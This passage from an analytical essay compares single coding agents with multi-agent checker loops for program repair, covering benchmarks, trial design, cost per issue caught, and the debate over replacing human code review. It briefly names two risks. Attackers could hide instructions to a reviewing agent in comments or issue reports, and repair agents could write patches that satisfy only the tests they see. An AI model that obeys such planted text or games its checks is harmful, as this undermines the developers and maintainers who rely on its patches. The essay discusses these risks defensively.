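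### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison between separate reviewers and a single agent should give both sides the same model and the same budget. If the models differ, the result may only reflect which model is better. Budget matters because reviewers add cost. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), coding agents repaired pull requests that violated rules, and adding an external checker raised the cost per change from $0.18 to $0.42 with Haiku 4.5, from $0.06 to $0.17 with Sonnet 5.5 and from $0.91 to $1.73 with Fable 5.1. An agent working alone could have made roughly two attempts for that money.

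The single agent also needs good instructions. If researchers tell the checker to list requirements and test unusual inputs, but tell the single agent only to fix the bug, the comparison mostly tests the prompts. Finally, researchers should measure the quality of the patch, not the comments, because a clear and relevant comment may not lead to better code.

Even a fair comparison doesn't show what caused a gain, because adding a reviewer can change four things at once: the repairer gets another attempt, an agent reads the patch in a fresh context, a different model may get involved, and one agent has the sole job of finding faults. Knowing which of these helps is useful because some take much less work than others. For instance, any team can open a new session without building a multi-agent system.

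### Another attempt

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) measured how much retries help with and without information about the failed attempt. Three sizes of the model Qwen2.5-Coder wrote Python functions for 378 small tasks. When a function failed its tests, the model got up to eight retries. The retry prompt contained either the original task alone, the task and the failed program with a note that it was wrong, or the task and the failed program with the test output. A fourth condition added a request to diagnose the fault before rewriting the program. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

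| Model size | One attempt | Task only | Note that it was wrong | Test output | Test output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, asking the same question again added 18.3 points over a single attempt, while providing the test output added 12.2 points and used about twice as many tokens. The difference between the test output and the bare note was within the range of chance. Verma's explanation is that a model anchors on its failed program. When the prompt included that program, 33 to 68 percent of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14 percent when it didn't.

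This result doesn't justify dropping the checker, because the retries stopped as soon as a program passed the tests used for scoring, which in effect gave them a perfect checker. A team without those tests would have eight programs and no sure way to choose among them. The result is more relevant to what happens after a rejection, when starting over may work better than revising.

This finding may not apply to current models, though. Showing a model its failed program lowered the score by 13.8 points for a model that solved 20 percent of the tasks at the first attempt, but by only 1.9 points for one that solved 71 percent. A short function also takes much less work to rewrite than a patch to a large repository.

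Many gains that researchers credit to reviewing could come partly from the extra attempt. Xiang and colleagues' experiment, for example, had no condition in which GPT-5.5 simply solved each problem twice. One of Claude's successful reviews only removed formatting marks that had kept the grader from reading the program. The debate in *TraceRepair* added extra attempts as well as criticism. Even *RECAP*, whose purpose is to shorten patches, increased the number of solved tasks for three of four repair systems, so almost any further pass over a set of patches seems to repair some of them.

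### A fresh context or a different model

Khullar and colleagues found that models judged patches more accurately in a new conversation, which is a good reason to start one for the checker. But a fresh context can also help the agent that writes the code. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had agents build whole programs, with up to 20 hours of agent time per run. On three hard tasks, they compared an agent that kept resuming one conversation with a series of new sessions, each taking over the code from the one before.

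The new sessions made faster early progress on all three tasks with both models tested, but they finished clearly ahead on only one task, with one model. In the long conversations, the agent tended to keep making small edits to the same code with little improvement, which resembles the anchoring that Verma describes. A team could therefore get some of the benefit of a fresh context by restarting the repairer, without adding a reviewer.

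When adding a different model improves review, it is hard to tell whether the gain comes from using two models or from the added model being better. In Song's experiment with planted errors, two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may be due to GPT-5.4's ability rather than the mixture. Mixing models also did better in GitHub's comparison at $3 per review, but GitHub counted the bugs the reviewers found, not the patches that improved as a result.

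If a better model is available, having it write the code may be cheaper than having it review a weaker model's code. On Xiang and colleagues' programming problems, Claude alone did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with a review by Claude, and it cost 23 cents per problem instead of 44. GPT-5.5 reviewing its own work did worse than either and cost 31 cents, more than Claude alone.

### One prompt against 18 specialists

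In *When Single Agent Is Enough*, Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026) compared groups of reviewer agents with single agents that had the same instructions or tools. They randomly sampled 328 changes to Java programs from a public dataset. Each change came with a human reviewer's comment and the improved version that a developer then wrote. All the systems ran on GPT-4o-mini.

The first group was *Hydra Reviewer*, an existing system with 18 specialists. Each specialist comments on one aspect of the code, such as syntax, security, performance or variable naming, then checks its comment and removes anything irrelevant to that aspect. Another call to the model filters and merges the 18 comments. For the single-agent version, Li and colleagues used a baseline by Hydra Reviewer's developers that puts the 18 sets of instructions into one prompt.

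Li and colleagues built the second pair themselves, using agents that alternate between reasoning and calling tools, such as those for predicting defects, suggesting repairs and checking formatting. The single agent had all the tools. Each agent in the group had one specialist tool, plus the tools for reading related code, and decided whether to pass the work to another agent or write the final comment.

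Language models then graded the comments. In the table, a comment is "valid" if it explicitly asks for a change that would improve the patch.

| | Hydra Reviewer | One merged prompt | Group with tools | One agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate comments | 48.6% | 55.8% | 74.9% | 63.6% |
| Partly accurate comments | 21.0% | 15.4% | 11.0% | 25.7% |
| Valid comments | 89.3% | 94.7% | 79.6% | 97.8% |
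| Conciseness, out of 10 | 6.28 | 7.42 | 6.68 | 6.87 |
| Clarity, out of 10 | 7.97 | 8.68 | 8.22 | 8.61 |
| Relevance, out of 10 | 8.27 | 8.72 | 8.23 | 8.56 |
| Tokens per review | 47,222 | 1,610 | 35,031 | 3,667 |

The merged prompt gave better comments than Hydra Reviewer with about one twenty-ninth of the tokens. The results for the agents with tools are more mixed. The group's comments were fully accurate 11 percentage points more often, which is a large difference, although Li and colleagues call the single agent only slightly less accurate. The difference matters in a repair loop, where the repairer may act on every false statement in a comment. However, about a fifth of the group's comments didn't ask for any useful change, and 14.1 percent were entirely wrong, compared with 10.7 percent of the single agent's.

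A human reviewer had commented on every change in the dataset, so the experiment can't measure how often each system would criticize a patch that needed no changes, which is the most harmful error in a loop.

To measure the effect on the patches, Li and colleagues had a separate tool based on ChatGPT revise each patch according to the comments. The revised patches were about equally close to the developers' own versions under all four systems, scoring 0.40 to 0.42 on a similarity measure called CodeBLEU. Eighteen model judges then counted the remaining problems, each looking for one kind. Patches revised with Hydra Reviewer's comments had significantly more problems in 15 of the 18 categories. For code that does the wrong thing, patches averaged 1.64 problems with Hydra Reviewer and 0.94 with the merged prompt. The two systems with tools did about equally well.

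In the other test, the systems revised the patches using the human reviewers' comments. The merged prompt left significantly fewer problems in 14 categories, but Hydra Reviewer left slightly fewer in the other four, which include code that does the wrong thing (0.76 against 0.82) and invalid syntax (0.62 against 0.77). A team that repairs bugs cares more about those two than about naming or comment style, so the merged prompt's lead matters less to it than the count of 14 suggests. The single agent with tools matched the group of agents it was compared with in 16 categories and did better in the other two.

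Nobody ran any tests, so we don't know whether the revised patches worked. The judges are an uncertain substitute for tests, since their counts agreed only moderately with those of two experienced developers on 100 patches (correlations between 0.40 and 0.68). GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and a newer model might coordinate a group better or need the group even less.

The budgets didn't match either, but the difference favored the groups. One review by Hydra Reviewer cost as much as 29 runs of the merged prompt. The judges' prompts were adapted from Hydra Reviewer's own, which should also have helped it, if anything. The result is therefore quite strong evidence against this particular design, but weaker evidence against specialists in general, because Hydra Reviewer's comments pass through two cleaning steps and a merger, any of which could lose or distort a correct finding.

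### A second look at 500 patches

A larger experiment did use hidden tests. In an appendix to *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote a patch for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and then reviewed it in a second pass. For the review, it received written procedures for questioning its assumptions and tracing how the code would run. It was instructed not to run tests in either pass.

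The first patches solved 407 tasks and the reviewed ones solved 413. The review repaired eight patches and broke two. Of the other 490 patches, 405 passed and 85 failed both times.

A *sign test* shows how easily chance could produce an eight-to-two split or a more uneven one. It uses only the ten tasks whose result changed. If the review were as likely to break a patch as to repair one, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss. Ten tosses have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences, and 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 of them contain eight or more heads, so the probability of at least eight repairs is 56/1,024 = 0.055. The usual two-sided test also counts equally uneven splits in the other direction, which doubles the probability to p = 0.109.

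A review with no real effect would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine, which is too often to rule out chance. The review repaired 8 of 93 failing patches and broke 2 of 407 working ones, and those ten changes are too few to show whether it helped. With one more repair and one fewer broken patch, the result would have been p = 0.02.

Both losses came from unnecessary or careless edits. In Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation, the review removed the part of the first patch's fix that formatted certain parameters separately. In SymPy, an algebra library, the review added a condition that read a variable before it had a value. All the existing tests that the benchmark tracks still passed, 40 for Sphinx and 25 for SymPy, and only the test for the issue failed. Running a test of the issue before and after the review would probably have caught both errors,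 and the system could then have kept the first patch.

The hidden tests may also have missed some of the benefit. The review changed 86 of the 405 patches that passed both times, and Zhai and colleagues think 60 of these changes corrected a possible fault. They later ran code for nine of the cases. In six, the first patch mishandled something that the issue or the project's documentation supported, and the reviewed patch handled it correctly. They chose these nine because earlier records already described a failure, so the proportion may not hold for the rest.

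The main weakness is that only the reviewed patches received extra computation. The model also seems to have continued in the same conversation, so this was a second pass by one agent rather than a separate reviewer.

A smaller comparison with Claude Opus 4.8 included an ordinary review without the special procedures. Both reviews started from the same patch and conversation. Of 45 selected tasks, 44 were completed. The first patches solved 33 of them, as did the patches reviewed with the procedures, while those given an ordinary review solved 32. The procedures used 36 percent more output tokens than the ordinary review and solved one more task, which is no evidence of an advantage. Neither review improved on the first patches overall, although the 11 unsolved tasks left little room to improve.

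### How much the content of a critique matters

A checker spends many of its tokens explaining what is wrong. A shorter answer would do if the repairer could find the fault itself once it knew something was wrong. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) offers some evidence for this from a different kind of task. Agents wrote programs that play games, manage a simulated online service or compile reports from several apps. Once finished, each program ran without the agent, and only the program's own checks could call the agent back.

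The researchers then changed the environment so that the programs failed. In the game Seaquest, a submarine collects divers, and one program checked that reaching a diver added one to the diver count. After a change made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached any, so the check had nothing to test and reported no failure, even though the number of rescues fell to zero. In four of the five kinds of task, the programs' checks missed at least half of the failures.

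The same agents could usually repair these failures once the researchers called them. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the Codex agent repaired 69 of the 77 missed failures in Seaquest, all 37 in the simulated service and all 55 in the reports. It did about as well whether the call contained a report on the failure, only an alert or nothing. Two weaker models, Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, mostly failed to repair the service programs even when called.

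Better detection also helped much more than better repair. In simulated ten-day runs of Seaquest and the online service, a general-purpose monitor raised the value of the failing programs' work by 28 to 35 percent of its normal level compared with the programs' own checks. Pairing those checks with a perfect repairer raised it by only 1 to 3 percent.

Together with Verma's finding that test output did no better than a bare note, this suggests that a correct verdict helps more than a good explanation. But Cao and colleagues didn't study patches for reported issues. Their agents could run the program in the changed environment and watch it fail, which gave them most of what a report would have contained. The repairer in the Django task, however, could have tested a string and seen the right result. A bare rejection would give it a reason to look again, but no reason to try the number 1.

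The repair rates also cover only programs that had really failed, whereas a checker in a repair loop rejects good patches too. When that happens, an explanation with a concrete input also lets the repairer show that the supposed fault doesn't exist.

*Collaborative Agents for Automated Program Repair in Ruby* (Akbarpour, Benis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one agent writes tests and another explains why the program fails. The system repaired 67 percent of a set of faulty Ruby programs. The rate dropped by 19.3 points without the explanations and by 18.1 points without the generated tests. This suggests that such tests and explanations can matter a great deal, at least on short competition problems. However, a single agent could write both, and the results don't show how well the system could have done with extra attempts in place of either one.

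### The case for one well-instructed agent

The best argument for a single agent is that almost anything a developer asks of a checker can go into the repairer's instructions. The repairer already knows the code, and no information gets lost between agents. Lyu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence, although they studied building whole programs, and their extra agents both wrote and tested code.

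On randomly chosen tasks, letting an agent delegate work to parallel subagents raised the hidden-test pass rate by about 1 to 5 points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. The subagents helped more on hard tasks, apparently because the single agent stopped too early. In one of these tasks, the agent had to rebuild a database tool and could run the original to see how it behaved. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47 percent of the hidden tests alone and 77 percent with subagents. When the researchers told the single agent to try out the original tool's whole interface first and check every recorded behavior before finishing, it passed 75 percent.

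The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88 percent alone without this instruction, and adding subagents raised its score by only two points. If models increasingly check their own work unprompted, the advantage of a separate checker should shrink. Consistent with this, Claude Opus 4.7 gained nothing from reviewing its own solutions in Xiang and colleagues' experiment.

Lyu and colleagues' instruction worked so well partly because the agent had the original program to compare with. An agent that fixes a reported issue usually has only the text of the issue, and it may misread that text the same way when writing the patch and when checking it. Groups of agents also did better in some longer runs. On one hard task where the single agent had put nearly all its code in one file, the group did clearly better at equal cost.

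*CodeTeam* (2026), which also covers building whole repositories, reports a small advantage for a group of agents. The group passed 48.25 percent of the tests, compared with 45.80 percent for a single agent that used about the same amount of computing time. No system completed any task in full.

More general studies, several of them summarized by Li and colleagues, mostly favor single agents or find little difference. Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, found that groups often don't significantly outperform a strong single agent and may coordinate poorly. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems? Why Not Both?*, found that the gap between single agents and groups narrows on complex tasks as models improve. Xu and colleagues (2026) found that one agent working over several turns can match or beat a group of agents running on the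 same model, and do so more efficiently. Their result seems plausible, since such a group has no knowledge that the single agent lacks. But a checker that runs a new test obtains new information, so these findings apply less to it than to agents that only exchange opinions.

### The case for a separate checker

An agent that writes both the patch and its tests can make the same mistake in both. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (Chen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes icat-agent, which is designed to prevent this. A Validator agent writes tests from the issue, while a Patch Editor agent writes the fix. The Validator sees the patch but not the reasoning behind it. The Patch Editor learns whether its patch passed and what still fails, but it can't read the tests, which makes it harder to write a patch that satisfies only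 those tests.

One issue the system solved concerned how Django simplifies URL patterns. The same boundary error affected two related functions, and the single agent mini-SWE-agent corrected only one. The Validator's tests covered both, so the Patch Editor had to keep working until it had fixed both. An agent can easily miss this sort of error when it tests only what it has just changed.

The results are the best evidence that a separate checker beats a single agent at a similar cost. The table shows the number of tasks solved and, where Chen and colleagues had that figure, the average cost per task. The single agent was SWE-agent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and mini-SWE-agent for the other models.

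| Benchmark and model | Single agent | icat-agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax M2.5 | 379 of 500, $0.07 | 397 of 500, $0.08 |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5-mini | 281 of 500, $0.05 | 323 of 500, $0.07 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 319 of 731, cost unknown | 454 of 731, $1.27 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 | 431 of 731, cost unknown | 493 of 731, $1.49 |

With MiniMax M2.5, icat-agent solved 37 tasks that mini-SWE-agent didn't, while mini-SWE-agent solved 19 that icat-agent didn't (sign test, p ≈ 0.02). With GPT-5-mini, the split was 65 to 23, which would almost never happen by chance. The budgets weren't exactly equal, but an extra cent or two would not have paid for a full second attempt by the single agent.

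These gains can't all be credited to the Validator, because the system also has better tools for reading code and an "Explorer" agent that searches the repository when the issue is vague. A second comparison suggests that dividing the work isn't enough by itself. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Code separate agents for exploring, editing and validating, with a central agent to coordinate them. With GPT-5.4, this setup solved 447 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, only 16 more than the single agent, at $2.67 per task. The information the agents share may therefore matter more than the number of agents.

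The Validator didn't prevent every mistake. In another Django task, the Patch Editor wrote the correct one-line fix and received a passing result, but then made an unrelated change that broke the patch. The Validator's tests didn't cover the affected code. A program that freezes the accepted patch would have prevented this failure.

*Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain with a system called DeskCheck. Its agents trace by hand how the patched code would run, compare the patch with a list of requirements from the issue, and work out varied inputs and expected results before they write any tests. In one task, a function had to recognize items that aren't books. The single agent tested it with "DVD" and "Audiobook" and submitted a faulty patch, which failed hidden tests that included the lower-case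 inputs "dvd" and "audio cassette". DeskCheck solved the task because its agents had to consider different kinds of input.

On the 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, DeskCheck improved on mini-SWE-agent by 6.3 to 10.5 percent, depending on the model. It used 7.6 percent more tokens on average, and the extra tokens are unlikely to explain much of the difference. In a separate ablation, Liu and colleagues added the required reasoning one stage at a time, and the share of tasks solved rose from 53 to 68 percent. This result supports careful checking but doesn't show that the checking requires separate agents.

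DeskCheck's agents beat a single agent, mini-SWE-agent, at nearly the same cost, but mini-SWE-agent never received the same instructions, so the instructions rather than the separate checker may explain the difference. To test this, researchers could give mini-SWE-agent DeskCheck's list of checks and have it write its tests from the issue before it starts on the patch. If icat-agent or DeskCheck still solved more tasks at the same cost, separating the roles would be the most likely reason.

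## Measuring cost and benefit on one's own code, and when a person should approve

In published comparisons, icat-agent did better than a single agent, while Hydra Reviewer mostly did worse. A team can't infer from these results what extra roles would do for its own code, which may also be harder for agents than a public benchmark. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of ten tasks from private company codebases, the top score was 38.8 percent, by Claude Code with Fable 5.1. The older GPT-5.5 solved 81 percent of the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Ten tasks are too few to measure the gap well, but the gap is large enough to justify testing agents on one's own code.

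### A paired trial

In a *paired trial*, both systems attempt the same tasks, so an unusually hard task counts equally against both. A trial of the repair loop could go like this:

1. The team collects old bugs for which it still has the issue report, the code before the fix, and a test that fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. It picks them at random, because the bugs people remember are rarely typical.
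2. Someone checks the tests and removes the later history from the agents' copy of the repository, since an agent could find the fix there.
3. The repairer writes one patch for each task, and the program saves it.
4. Work continues from that patch in two separate copies. In one, the checker and the optimizer do their jobs. In the other, the repairer gets the same amount of money to review its patch or start again, along with the instructions that the checker receives.
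5. The team runs the hidden tests on the saved patch and on both final patches.

Comparing each final patch with the saved one shows how many patches were repaired and how many were broken. Comparing the two final patches shows whether separate roles were the better use of the money. The budget should include the cost of failed runs and of running tests.

The second step takes the most care. OpenAI warns that tests from past pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to validate one particular change. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, checks for such tests when it builds its benchmark FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that each task's author tries to pass the tests with a deliberately wrong patch, then writes a correct patch that differs from the original. The tests are too weak if the wrong patch passes and too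 strict if the correct one fails. Leaks are also a risk, so a run scores zero if graders flag it for unfair use of the internet, such as consulting a source that contains the solution (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*).

Merged patches still need testing, because a merge shows only that a maintainer accepted the patch. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' fixes for slow code. Of the 30 merged fixes, 9 brought no significant speedup or made the program slower, and nearly half changed the program's behavior on inputs that their tests never reached.

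### How many tasks the trial needs

Suppose that the trial has 1,000 tasks and ends like this (the counts are invented):

| | Loop solved it | Loop failed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent solved it | 690 | 20 |
| Single agent failed | 40 | 250 |

The loop solved 730 tasks and the single agent 710, a gain of two percentage points. Only the 60 tasks with different results help to tell the systems apart. If the systems were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favor either one, as in the sign test in the previous section. The difference in tasks solved would then vary around zero with a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7. The actual difference of 20 is 2.6 standard deviations, beyond the usual threshold of 1.96.

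However, another trial of the same size could easily fall short of the threshold by bad luck. For an 80 percent chance of reaching it, the expected difference has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations. Let *n* be the number of tasks, *c* the share with different results and *g* the gain. The expected difference is then *gn* and the standard deviation is about √(*cn*), so

n = 2.8² × c / g² = 7.84 × c / g²

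With *c* = 0.06 and *g* = 0.02, the trial needs 1,176 tasks. The number depends heavily on how often the results differ:

| Only the loop solves | Only the single agent solves | Tasks needed to detect a two-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 392 |
| 3% | 1% | 784 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,176 |
| 6% | 4% | 1,960 |
| 11% | 9% | 3,920 |

Both arms of the trial should start from the same saved patch, because separate runs can differ by luck. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own 500 patches, the result changed on only 2 percent of the tasks. When icat-agent and mini-SWE-agent each started from scratch with GPT-5-mini, their results differed on almost 18 percent. Much of that difference is probably luck, since the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Running every task several times and averaging the results also reduces the effect of luck, but repeated runs of a task still count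 as only one task.

Most teams don't have 1,176 suitable bugs. With 300 tasks, if the loop and the single agent get different results on 6 percent of them, the smallest gain a trial can reliably detect is about four points. A smaller trial can still be useful if the team reports a range instead of "no significant difference". If the loop solved 11 of the 300 tasks that the single agent missed, and the single agent solved 7 that the loop missed, the gain is 1.3 points, but anything from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.1 would fit the data. That range rules out a ten-point gain, which may be all the team needs to know if the loop is expensive.

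Grading each task carefully leaves time for fewer tasks. The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's tasks spent more than 40 hours on each, and at that rate 1,176 tasks would take more than 47,000 hours. It takes less time to have a developer inspect only the 70 or so tasks on which the two systems get different test results, without knowing which system wrote which patch. The developer should also check a random sample of the other tasks, because two patches can pass the same weak test when only one of them is correct.

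### What each further issue costs

Once a team has estimated the gain from a checker, it can calculate the cost of each additional correct patch. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, an external checker added 24 cents per change with Haiku 4.5. If such a checker raised the share of correct patches by two percentage points, each additional correct patch would cost $0.24 / 0.02 = $12.

GitHub's three review tiers allow a similar calculation with published figures. Pogorelec gives median costs of $0.19, $1.18 and $7.90 per review for Lite, Balanced and Max, and estimated catch rates of 57, 61 and 67 percent. If a change contains *k* issues on average, the cost of each further issue caught is

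(difference in price) / (difference in catch rate × k)

Moving from Lite to Balanced costs $0.99 more and catches 0.04*k* more issues, so each additional issue costs $24.75 / *k*. Moving from Balanced to Max costs $6.72 more and catches 0.06*k* more issues, or $112 / *k* per additional issue.

| Issues per change (*k*) | First step: no review to Lite | Lite to Balanced | Balanced to Max |
|---|---|---|---|
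| 0.1 | $3.33 | $248 | $1,120 |
| 0.5 | $0.67 | $50 | $224 |
| 1.25 | $0.27 | $20 | $90 |
| 2 | $0.17 | $12 | $56 |

GitHub's own figures suggest that *k* is around 1.25. Balanced leaves just over one comment per review, and 75 percent of its comments point to real issues, so it finds a little over 0.75 real issues per change. If that is 61 percent of the real issues in a change, the total is about 1.25. This total includes issues of every severity, so *k* would be much lower for a team that counts only serious bugs.

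The catch rates of Max and Balanced are just six points apart, but the number of comments suggests a larger difference. Max leaves about two comments per review. If three quarters of those were right, it would find 1.5 real issues per change, twice as many as Balanced, and each additional issue would cost only about $9. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that the internal pull requests on which GitHub tested Max contained more issues to find. The $90 estimate is also uncertain, because it would double if the true difference in catch rates were three points instead of six.

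False comments add to the cost of Max, which leaves at least 0.25 more of them per review than Balanced. If a developer paid $60 an hour needs ten minutes to dismiss each one, the extra false comments add $2.50 per change and raise the cost of each additional issue from $90 to about $123.

Whether a tier is worth its price depends on how much a missed issue costs. If the average is $50, Balanced is worth its price at 1.25 issues per change, but Max isn't. At $500, Max is worth it too, even with only one issue per four changes. However, a few issues may account for most of the average. If one issue in 50 causes a $10,000 outage and the rest cost nothing, the average is $200, but the outages probably come from a few parts of the program, so it would be cheaper to use Max only there. GitHub lets a team set the tier for each review requested through the API, so a team could automate this. It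 could also request two tiers on the same pull requests and measure the difference in catch rates.

### What to log

A trial describes the system on the day of the test. Models, prompts and the code all change afterwards, so the program should record the following for every patch, along with the model version and the prompts:

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patches the checker rejects | A sudden rise points to worse patches or a stricter checker | It doesn't separate right rejections from wrong ones |
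| Rounds per patch | Many rounds suggest vague or conflicting objections | A checker that accepts everything keeps the number low |
| Reversals, meaning verdicts that a person or a later test overturned | The checker's errors | It covers only patches that got a second look |
| Lines of program code the optimizer removed, and how often the second check rejected the result | Whether the optimizer is earning its cost | A large number may include code that the program needed |
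| Reverts and follow-up fixes after merging | Defects that got past every reviewer | They come late, and only for defects that somebody noticed |

The rate of later reverts can stay flat while reviewing gets much worse, even though it seems the most objective of these measures. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their merged pull requests with AI. They reached the target after ten months. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, even though people reviewed a smaller share of the code. This is somewhat reassuring, but He and colleagues note that a growing volume of pull requests dilutes the revert rate, and that counting reverts doesn't capture incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

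A random audit helps estimate how often the checker is wrong. The program could send 5 percent of the accepted patches and 5 percent of the rejected ones to a developer, without the checker's verdict. Without the rejected patches, nobody would find out how many good patches the checker turned away. If the developer finds defects in 5 of 100 accepted patches, the true rate is probably between 2 and 11 percent.

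Few organizations seem to record much of this. In a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 24 percent of respondents' organizations tracked no review metrics, and 30 percent tracked how many tokens their AI tools use, but only 22 percent tracked defects that reach production (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). GitHub added tracking of review outcomes by repository in November 2026, which should make some of these records easier to keep.

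### The argument for ending human review

If agents can find errors in a patch, a person may not need to approve it as well. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that most changes shouldn't require a person's approval. Developers at large organizations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours reviewing code, and patch authors often wait more than a day for a response. Yet reviewers mostly correct style and ask questions. Monperrus cites a study of Microsoft's code reviews whose title says that they "do not find bugs".

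Agents make this worse because they write large amounts of plausible code whose errors are hard to see in a diff. The reviewer approves because the code looks right and the tests pass. On this view, a checker agent should be compared with a busy colleague who clicks "approve", not with a careful expert with plenty of time. The checker can read whole files, run the tests and check every change equally thoroughly. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code and anything an agent flags as uncertain.

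Data from He et al. support the point about busy colleagues. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with at least one written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that got automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People commented on a larger number of pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

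The LeadDev survey gives a similar picture, although CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for it. Of the 377 engineers and managers surveyed, 47 percent said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. But 82 percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58 percent said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11 percent mostly check that the code runs and passes tests. The 47 percent figure doesn't distinguish reviews in the original conversation from reviews in a fresh one, which made a clear difference in Khullar and colleagues' experiment.

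### Replies to the argument

This evidence shows that hurried human review is weak, but not that agents' review is good enough to replace it. Monperrus ran no new experiment and relies heavily on agents' success at writing patches, which is a different skill from judging them. The review agents in *CR-Bench-v2* missed most of the known defects, and most of the patches that Guo and colleagues' cascade accepted were defective. However, nobody measured human reviewers on those patches, and CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than paid reviewers did.

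Monperrus proposes two safeguards against agents silently approving bad patches: several independent agents should have to agree before a merge, and agents should learn to answer "I don't know". If every reviewer must accept, a single objection blocks the patch. With the three independent reviewers from the earlier example, this would raise the false alarm rate from 10 to 27 percent, and it would help much less if the reviewers shared blind spots. Agreement is also a poor sign of certainty. All five of the Llama model's votes accepted the flawed Django guard, so a system that calls a person only when an agent is unsure would have merged that patch.

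Another objection is that attackers could hide an instruction to the reviewing agent in a comment or a variable name. Monperrus concedes that no defense fully solves this. In a repair loop, attackers could also hide an instruction in the issue report, because on many projects anyone can file one.

He argues more convincingly that architecture belongs in design documents rather than in reviews of individual changes. He would leave uncertain and high-risk changes to people, but someone must still be accountable for the rest. The survey asked who is responsible when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Forty-eight percent named the person who requested the change, and 14 percent named the person who approved it.

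### What maintainers accept

Maintainers check more than whether a patch behaves correctly, which is partly why those in METR's study would have rejected so many passing patches. The FrontierCode benchmark covers newer models. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and listed the faults that would stop them from merging a patch, including unrelated changes and tests that already pass on the old code. A patch with any such fault scores zero. When Cognition released the benchmark in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8 percent on all the tasks and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. Stronger models have come out since, and Cognition has replaced the tasks with a new version. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six current models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, though it used Epoch AI's work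 tasks and didn't study patches.

One FrontierCode task is to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints every warning in a C++ program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The output is identical, so tests of behavior would pass. The maintainer still refuses the patch, because if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` prints, the lines of a single warning will go to different places. A checker could enforce this preference if someone had written it down, and human review is partly how a team discovers which preferences it needs to write down.

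### Which patches a person should read

The arithmetic used for GitHub's tiers also works for human review. Suppose that reading a patch properly takes 15 minutes and costs $20, that 5 percent of the patches reaching the reviewer are defective, and that the reviewer catches 30 percent of those. A thousand reviews then cost $20,000 and catch 15 defects, or about $1,300 per defect. That is too much to pay to catch a misaligned button, but very little to catch an error in a payment system. If 20 percent of the patches are defective, the cost falls to about $330 per defect. A reviewer who approves patches without reading them catches no defects, so any time spent on those approvals is wasted.

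Requiring a person to approve every patch therefore makes little sense if it leads people to approve patches without reading them. But the checker's confidence shouldn't be the only basis for choosing which patches to read. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that changes to payments, authorization rules, database structure and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that part of the code, whoever wrote the change. An ordinary program can apply most of this rule from the list of changed files. Gill has a product to sell, but this rule gives work to people rather than to the product. CodeRabbit says it merges most of its own low-risk changes without human review.

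A repair loop should also bring in a person when the checker returns "uncertain", the rounds run out, or the optimizer proposes deleting behavior that the issue doesn't mention. The person should receive the patch and the specific question, such as whether existing callers of the Django query need a warning first. A maintainer can probably answer that in a minute.

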